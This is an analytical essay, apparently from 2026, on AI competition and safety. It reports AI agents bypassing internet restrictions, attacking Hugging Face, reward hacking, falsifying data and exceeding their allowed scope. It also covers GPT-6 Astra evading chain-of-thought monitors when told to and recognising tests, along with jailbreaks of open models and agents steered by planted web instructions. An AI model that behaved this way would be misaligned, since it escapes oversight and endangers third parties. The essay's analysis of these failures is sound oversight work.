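The closest real parallel to the quick fixes in *AI 2027* came before the break-in. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's engineers repaired the shared service and restricted what agents could do with it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. The repair had blocked one route but had not changed the agents' tendency to look for others.

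Part of that tendency may have come from training. Axios reports that OpenAI's investigators found a training run in which agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the tools they needed were missing or broken, and sometimes earned rewards for it. In one case, an agent got full credit for copying the answer from the program it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI has since changed how it gives rewards, which addresses the cause more directly, and has built new tests from earlier failures.

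A model can improve on such tests without becoming safer elsewhere. Suppose retraining has an even chance of curing a misaligned model. If it works, the warning sign always disappears, but the sign also disappears 60 percent of the time when retraining fails. A company that sees the sign disappear should then be about 63 percent confident that the model is cured. Suppose the company also runs a new test, unlike anything in the model's training, that would catch four out of five uncured models. If the model passes, the company's confidence should rise to 89 percent. The new test takes time to design, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to skip it.

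The speed of development makes this temptation stronger. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on LessWrong, claims that OpenAI could train a successor to Astra largely within a week. If so, several new versions could appear during a month-long investigation.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, 39 days after linking its agents to the attack. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place, and it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. That is a long wait for a company with close rivals, but OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

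### The release of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" on the launch page. The system card, published the same day, gave a more cautious account. Developers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. Astra's chain of thought was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour, and Astra had more control over what it wrote there. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

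OpenAI released Astra anyway because its other tests suggested that Astra was better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulation of coding tasks, Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra received 34. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. It said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a limit unless it found new ways to show that a model was aligned, but it did not say what the limit was.

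Good behaviour in tests means less if the model can tell that it is being tested. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, suggests that Astra might recognise tests more often than it writes down. It also cites a UK AISI measurement in which Astra solved maths problems of up to about 30 minutes half the time without any written reasoning, almost eight times longer than the next best model. Reading the model's reasoning can therefore miss thoughts that it doesn't need to write down.

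OpenAI tried to correct for test awareness by comparing only tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This is good evidence against the idea that Astra behaves well only when it says it is being tested, but it can't rule out that Astra recognized tests without saying so. On 9 September, OpenAI updated the card to note that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

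Two outside groups examined Astra's alignment before its release. Their findings, as reported in the system card, are more specific than Rodriguez's claim that testers couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, with fast access to the model and its reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it used. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Even if Astra had recognised half of the data tasks as tests and behaved well in all of those, it would have falsified data in only 0.34 percent of the others. Apollo's doubt therefore matters mainly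 if Astra often recognises tests without mentioning it.

UK AISI found worrying behavior when it simulated difficult hacking tests in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked out-of-bounds software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more clearly. It often asked permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. UK AISI couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that the environment was fake had affected its behavior. In separate tests that placed Astra as a research assistant inside an AI company, it never sabotaged safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of test.

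OpenAI released Astra knowing that Apollo considered its own results uninformative and that UK AISI had seen the model exceed its instructions in simulations. Neither finding amounts to advice against the release, and OpenAI published both, but the outside evidence did not establish that Astra was safe. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, UK AISI reported that Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that Astra follows explicit restrictions better, because much of the trouble arose where the restrictions were vague.

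### From September to November

On 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

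A few days later Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had presented staying within scope as one of Astra's main improvements. If the report is right, that improvement did not reliably carry over to the next version.

Anthropic slowed down further in November, when it delayed its next training run and paused the general release of new advanced models.

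| Sign | Days to disclosure | Action | Cost | Condition for resuming | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model got around restrictions | Not public; disclosed several weeks after access returned | Suspended internal access | No figure | New monitoring caught most of the old failures | Whether tests based on old failures catch new ones |
| OpenAI's agents built a message board and attacked Hugging Face | About 56 from the internal sighting, 1 from finding the link | Ended the tests and the research model; paused some training | Two weeks of reinforcement learning; the largest run waited longer | New security and alignment requirements | How much training caused the behaviour |
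| Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor | Disclosed at release | Released it with more monitoring | Extra computing power | None, as OpenAI did not stop | Where OpenAI's limit lies |
| An OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot | About 5 | Paused work on the most capable models | No figure | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | Who checks that confidence |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope in tests | Unknown | Shelved the October release | A delayed product | Unclear | Whether the cause lies in training |
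| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | Roughly 90 to 120 | Halted external cyber tests; paused riskier training environments | Several weeks in those environments | Unclear | Why the breaches took months to come to light |

### What made the companies stop

The record suggests that developers do stop, at least partly, when their models show signs of misalignment. OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff, abandoned another, and delayed training and releases even though customers could easily leave. Anthropic also halted work. This counts against the strongest version of the fear in *AI 2027*, in which a developer keeps running a suspect model because a rival is two months behind.

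But the companies were slower to stop when nobody outside had been harmed. OpenAI's staff had three chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, when they saw the message board in May, received the alert in June and discovered the compromised service in July. Each time, they interrupted the hacking tests only briefly or not at all. We don't know whether fear of rivals influenced those decisions. The staff may simply have misjudged the danger, as people also do in organisations without competitors.

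The evidence better supports the view that developers resume on their own terms. In each OpenAI case where the conditions for resuming are public, the company set them and decided when it had met them. It announced the two-week pause in August only after the fact, so outsiders could not observe it or object to its length. The conditions were not necessarily weak, but under this arrangement a company could relax them when a rival pulled ahead, and outsiders would be unable to tell.

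Outside exposure seems to have affected what companies disclosed more than whether they stopped. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI connect the attack with its own agents, since both companies found the same stolen credentials. But OpenAI's own alert had already led it to end the tests. OpenAI also found the long-horizon model's failures without outside help. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and Meta reported a similar incident within weeks. This timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that one company's admission led others to look harder or speak sooner.

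OpenAI explained itself more fully at a time of publicity. On 29 July, Forlini (2026) contrasted OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Four weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report alongside a 91-page independent analysis by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. That same week, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

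OpenAI set limits even on the independent analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. The missed signs from May and June fell outside those dates, so the public knows about them mainly from OpenAI.

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants embedded evaluators to report incidents and to assess how companies train models, as well as the finished products. Evaluators with this access could have seen the message board in May. They would still have had to recognise what it meant, which OpenAI's staff did not, and they would have needed the authority to stop a test or the freedom to tell someone who could.

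## How racing spreads dangerous capabilities and weakens security

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause, monitor and withdraw their models in 2026 because they controlled the weights. Those measures did not restrict the same dangerous abilities in other people's models. Such abilities spread when a developer publishes a model's weights, rivals learn to build similar models, or somebody steals the weights, and competition affects all three.

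### Why trailing developers give models away

A company whose model is clearly second best will struggle to charge much for it, so it loses little revenue by publishing the weights and may gain users who would otherwise have gone to the leader. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that these users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own work and pay only for computing power, and that the developer can't change or withdraw it later. Some users may then buy hosting or support from the developer. The leading company has an incentive to keep its weights private, because its customers pay for access to a model they can't get elsewhere.

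Usage figures fit this account. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. The count comes from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, and was reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But closed providers took 96 percent of the marketplace's model revenue between May and September 2025, so giving models away seems to attract users more easily than it brings in money.

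Companies may also publish the weights of fewer models as they approach the frontier. When Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, the model scored nearly 13 points below GPT-4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, scored within three points of OpenAI's best model, and Meta sold access to it without publishing the weights. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored nine points higher, and kept the weights private. These are only two companies, and Meta may have had other reasons for withholding the weights. If the pattern holds, most published weights will come from companies a few months behind the leaders, and a profitable race attracts many such companies.

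A developer cannot take back published model weights. If it only sells access to a model, it can watch for misuse, block requests, ban users and fix weaknesses as people find them. After publishing the weights it can do none of this, and anyone can remove the remaining safeguards and run copies in private. UK AISI calls the resulting risk "persistent and irreversible". DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the institute's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

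### How far behind the open models are

The delay between a closed model and an open one of similar ability gives defenders time to prepare. Epoch AI estimates this delay by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average delay was about three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026.

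This method is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it outscores the older leader in 5 percent of the simulated re-estimates. If it must have the higher score outright, the delay for 2026 grows to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. By the stricter test, K2.6 was five months behind at release, and the delay grew each day after that. The true delay may be longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them to public ones, and companies with closed models sometimes don't release their best ones.

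A general index can also hide differences in dangerous skills. To measure hacking ability, UK AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst could solve to work for experts with more than ten years' experience. It also put them in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

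On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated network it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. No security staff defended the simulated network, so the results overstate what any of these models could do to a well-defended company. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full run through the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

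| Source | What it compares | Open models lag by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task a model completes half the time, data to September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
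| UK AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. This doesn't show that the gap had widened since July, because Barry used a different set of tests.

Racing can do harm even if the delay between closed and open models stays constant. Suppose closed models would reach some dangerous ability in 24 months, and open models five months after that. If racing doubled the pace at the frontier and the delay stayed the same, the ability would be public after 17 months instead of 29. Defenders who waited for the first closed model to show the ability would still have five months to prepare, but everyone would have a year less to improve security generally.

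### Learning from the leader

Rivals can also learn to build what the leader has built, and sometimes just knowing that it is possible helps them. Suppose a training method costs $500 million to develop and would be worth $1 billion if it worked. A company that gives it a 30 percent chance won't invest, because the expected return is only $300 million. If a competitor then shows that the method works, without revealing any technical details, and the company raises its estimate to 80 percent, the expected return rises to $800 million and the investment looks sensible.

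Staff who change jobs take what they know with them, including knowledge of what failed. Fierce competition spreads more knowledge this way, because companies bid for one another's researchers. It probably reduces the spread through published papers, since a company that fears its rivals has more reason to keep its methods secret.

A developer can distill a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger model's answers to a great many questions. It doesn't need that model's weights, and it avoids much of the cost of discovering how to get such answers. The new model may lack the original's safeguards, because the developer chooses which answers to train on.

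In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, or training their own models on its answers, on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed some 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also claimed that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month. Anthropic's figures come from its own logs, and it competes with all three companies. Outsiders can't check the figures or tell how many of the answers ended up in training.

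If the average answer contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), 16 million answers would total 32 billion tokens. Developers use trillions of tokens in the first stage of training, so distillation on this scale couldn't replace building a large model. It could help much more in the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason or use tools.

ChinaTalk's estimates imply that distillation and other forms of copying save Chinese developers about seven months. American companies could end distillation by not selling access to their models, but they need the sales to pay for computing power. Competition therefore gives trailing companies a reason to copy and leading ones a reason to keep selling to customers who might be copying them.

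### Stealing the weights

A thief who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, without the safeguards the developer applies when selling access. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers each would stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professional but opportunistic hackers, and level 3 stops criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 stops the ordinary operations of leading cyber powers, and level 5 their highest-priority ones. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum placed AI companies at level 2 or 3, where a determined state could probably get in.

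Racing weakens security partly because researchers work fastest when they can load any model for any experiment. RAND recommended keeping copies of model weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems and reducing the number of people with access to them. If each person with access had a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking the weights, deliberately or through a stolen password, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 10 percent with 100 people and 63 percent with 1,000.

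Growth also creates other security weaknesses. Every new data centre that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, and a company short of capacity has a reason to start using the data centre before its security staff finish checking it. Automated agents also work inside the company's network, often with their own passwords and permissions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a shared service in the company's research network. They weren't looking for weights, but a spy who could steer such an agent, perhaps by planting instructions in a web page it reads, might get further than an outside hacker.

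The value of stolen weights to a rival depends on how much time they save and how much that time matters. A company a year behind would save more time than one a month behind, but in a close race one month may decide who gets the customers or, if the leaders' predictions are right, who first automates AI research. Rapid progress also makes stolen weights outdated, so a competitor might have to steal again every few months. A criminal who only wants help with an attack needs the newest model less.

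Competition also gives companies more reason to protect their model weights, since a rival could use stolen ones. But as with other safety measures, companies may still spend too little on security, because most of the damage from a theft could fall on outsiders.

The best-known leaks involved people with legitimate access. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted the weights on an internet forum. In early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had shared privately. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. These cases support the worry about broad access, but we can learn little from them about espionage by states, which would try to leave no trace.

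Anthropic's decisions suggest that it doubted its defences in 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Anthropic had the money and market position to accept the delay, but a company struggling to keep up would find that harder.

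### What withholding Claude Mythos achieved

The clearest test of whether a developer can keep a dangerous ability from spreading began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find flaws in software and build exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join them into a complete one. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. They used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

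OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" within weeks of Mythos Preview doing so. OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Judged by that test alone, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview would have delayed wider access to this ability by less than a month.

But the test was too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, which people missed at first because the models already scored near the maximum on many early benchmarks. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second UK range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports.

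On 14 August, the Chinese lab Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Axios also observed that Chinese companies were pressing ahead with open models that are better at hacking, while some American companies slowed their releases. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an alternative to the restricted model Mythos and argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

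Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and planned to limit the most sensitive functions of its own service to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, said in The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons. Z.ai's description of the plan echoed Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so Anthropic's example may have had some influence, as Amodei's idea of a race to the top would predict. The weights were on Hugging Face by 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

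Z.ai reported these results itself:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | GLM-5.3 (August) | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attacks built in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: attacks built in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. According to KIberblick, Z.ai said these skills had grown faster than expected. Most of the improvement over two months was in building attacks, the ability that had worried Anthropic.

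The Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Anthropic's older Mythos Preview at exploiting vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser. When Anthropic ran both models on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

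On this evidence, Anthropic's restriction gave defenders four to five months before anyone could download a model about as good on at least one important test. Barry's wider set of tests suggests a little longer. A lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 in August level with the closed models of January and February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it had still not fully caught up with Mythos Preview by that measure.

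But these months measure how long Anthropic was ahead, which isn't quite the same as what withholding the model achieved. Anthropic could instead have sold access in April with safeguards, as it later did with the public version, Fable 5. Compared with that, withholding the model helped only to the extent that attackers would have got past the safeguards and started using it in April. An unauthorised group also gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches. This was less serious than if the group had obtained the weights, because Anthropic could still cut off its access.

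The restriction also set Anthropic back. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. Each month of delay also helps defenders less than the one before if they fix the easiest flaws first. If they repaired 20 percent of the remaining flaws every month, about 3,700 of 10,000 flaws would be left after four and a half months, and another two months would remove about 1,300 more.

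The more rivals a company has, the less time it can gain by withholding a model. Suppose each rival is equally likely to match the model at any point in the next 12 months, independently of the others. The first match then comes after six months on average with one rival, and after two months with five. The company can't control how many rivals it has, and the shorter delay may discourage other companies from withholding their own models.

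### From having a model to causing harm

An amateur running open models at home gets considerably weaker performance than the headline figures suggest, because the strongest models are too large for home computers. The published version of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists at least 64 specialised chips for running it. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Tom's Hardware reports that on the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

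Hardware is less of an obstacle to organised criminals, who can rent it. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of computing, at a cost of $20.40. The researcher knew what to ask for, and the flaws were already public.

Making biological weapons requires work with physical materials, so access to a model may matter less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. Some could use AI models and the rest only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically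 significant.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into capable virologists. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because only about nine people completed the sequence. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A combined analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. The models have improved a great deal since then, and the trial can't show how much they would help a trained biologist.

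Defenders gain from open weights too. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to The Standard. A company under attack can run such a model on its own machines, without sending confidential files to a supplier or waiting for the supplier to approve its requests. Small teams that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing got a comparable tool when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and can search their own code for flaws before criminals do.

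Fixing a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the update. Open-source projects such as Firefox publish corrected code before the new version reaches everyone, and an attacker can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such corrections into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each fix can therefore help attackers for a short time, and defenders would gain most from wider access to AI models if they could also get updates to users faster.

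## What experiments and field studies show about rivals cutting corners

Every frontier AI developer has rivals, so researchers can't compare the conduct of developers that face competition with that of developers that don't. Some researchers have instead set up games in which people race for money. Others have studied scientists, car testers and software companies facing different levels of competition.

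### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved the company forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it.

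A winner could later suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The researchers capped that chance at 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair.

Even with the 90 percent cap, a player could gain by taking a small risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and expects about 99 units. The other earns less than 9. If both choose Unsafe once, they tie again and expect only 54 units each.

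Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often with the 90 percent cap than with the 60 percent cap, and a separate gambling task to show which players would take more risks in the race. Instead, players behaved almost identically under the two caps, and the gambling task did not show who would take more risks. The payoffs may explain part of the similarity between the caps, because a single Unsafe choice against a cautious rival was worth about 103 units with the lower cap and 99 with the higher one, though a player who always chose Unsafe would have lost far more under the higher cap.

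The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Players who were behind also seemed to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead.

Such exploratory findings count for less than confirmed predictions, because researchers who look for many patterns will find some by luck. If someone tests 20 relationships and none is real, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass the usual test of statistical significance. The response to rivals remains significant after a correction for 20 tests, but the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, does not. That effect passed the usual test in one version of the analysis and failed in another, and in a simpler version the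 estimate was in the opposite direction.

Even the response to rivals is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 percent to only 57 percent, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance. But this analysis may hide some real copying, since pairs can become reckless by copying each other.

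Every participant in the experiment also faced one rival for the same prize, so we can't tell how people would have played alone or for a smaller prize. The setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven AI models play the same two-player game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). They compared 420 sequences of choices by the models with 340 by people from the earlier experiment.

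People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, while three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano's average was closest to people's, but it played differently. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, while no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

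Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time with the 10 percent cap and almost never with the 90 percent cap. This makes sense for a model playing against a copy of itself. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Unsafe expect about 61 units each with the low cap and 7 with the high one, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe.

The models also chose Unsafe far more often when the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. The share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' appetite for risk, measured before the game, had almost no relation to how they played. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence about human managers. They matter more if companies let AI make such decisions, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, because one sentence in a prompt could make a cautious system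 reckless.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five copies of a model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither showed the steady rise in unsafe choices that some theoretical models would predict as rivals are added, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

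It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested understanding only on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions about how a round changes the players' positions and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

### Scientists racing to publish

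Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these scores to test whether competition to publish first lowers quality. Its main analysis covers 16,215 structures. It estimates how important each project looked in advance, using details such as how many papers had already discussed the protein, and compares projects that ranked near the top with those near the bottom.

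Important projects were about 60 percent more likely than unimportant ones to involve a race between teams (roughly 10 percent did, compared with 6 percent). Scientists finished the important projects about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores follow a bell curve, the average important structure was worse than roughly three quarters of the unimportant ones.

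Allowing for the size and complexity of the proteins reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the gap doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to work on. The same scientists also did worse work on their important projects than on their less important ones, though this gap was about a quarter smaller than the original.

Hill and Stein then looked at publicly funded teams that aimed to map as many proteins as possible. These teams published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four fifths for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. The quality of their structures fell less as projects became more important. They also took less time on average to turn data into a finished structure, perhaps because they wrote fewer papers, so working quickly didn't always lead to poor results.

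The best evidence that competition causes the haste comes from a survey in which Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers in several fields thought a project faced. Those who expected strong competition reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks. Unlike the online game, this experiment changed competition itself, although survey answers may differ from what people do in a laboratory.

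Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023) that these races were not winner-take-all, and in the version published in 2025 they estimate that teams beaten to publication receive 21 percent fewer citations. Scientists evidently cut corners even when the loser keeps most of the reward.

Other scientists eventually made up most of the lost quality by redoing the work. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The harm was mostly wasted money because a poor protein structure can be replaced, but not every consequence of a rushed AI model can be undone.

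### Car testers with rivals nearby

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private businesses such as garages to do them. The state fixes the price, so the businesses can't compete by charging less. A customer whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to come back the following year, which gives a garage a reason to pass cars that should fail.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. About 7 percent of cars failed, so an extra competitor led a garage to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that it would otherwise have failed.

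Several comparisons suggest that competition caused the higher pass rates. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by city governments, couldn't lose customers, and their pass rates didn't rise when there were more garages nearby. The effect was also close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. It was about four times as strong for garages in their first year as for established ones.

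But the effect is small. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research, on an older kind of test, estimating that garages wrongly passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. On those figures, one more competitor would increase the number of wrongly passed cars by only 1 to 4 percent. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and further ones had less. Most cheating may therefore have little to do with how many rivals are nearby, although even an isolated garage could lose customers to one a few miles away.

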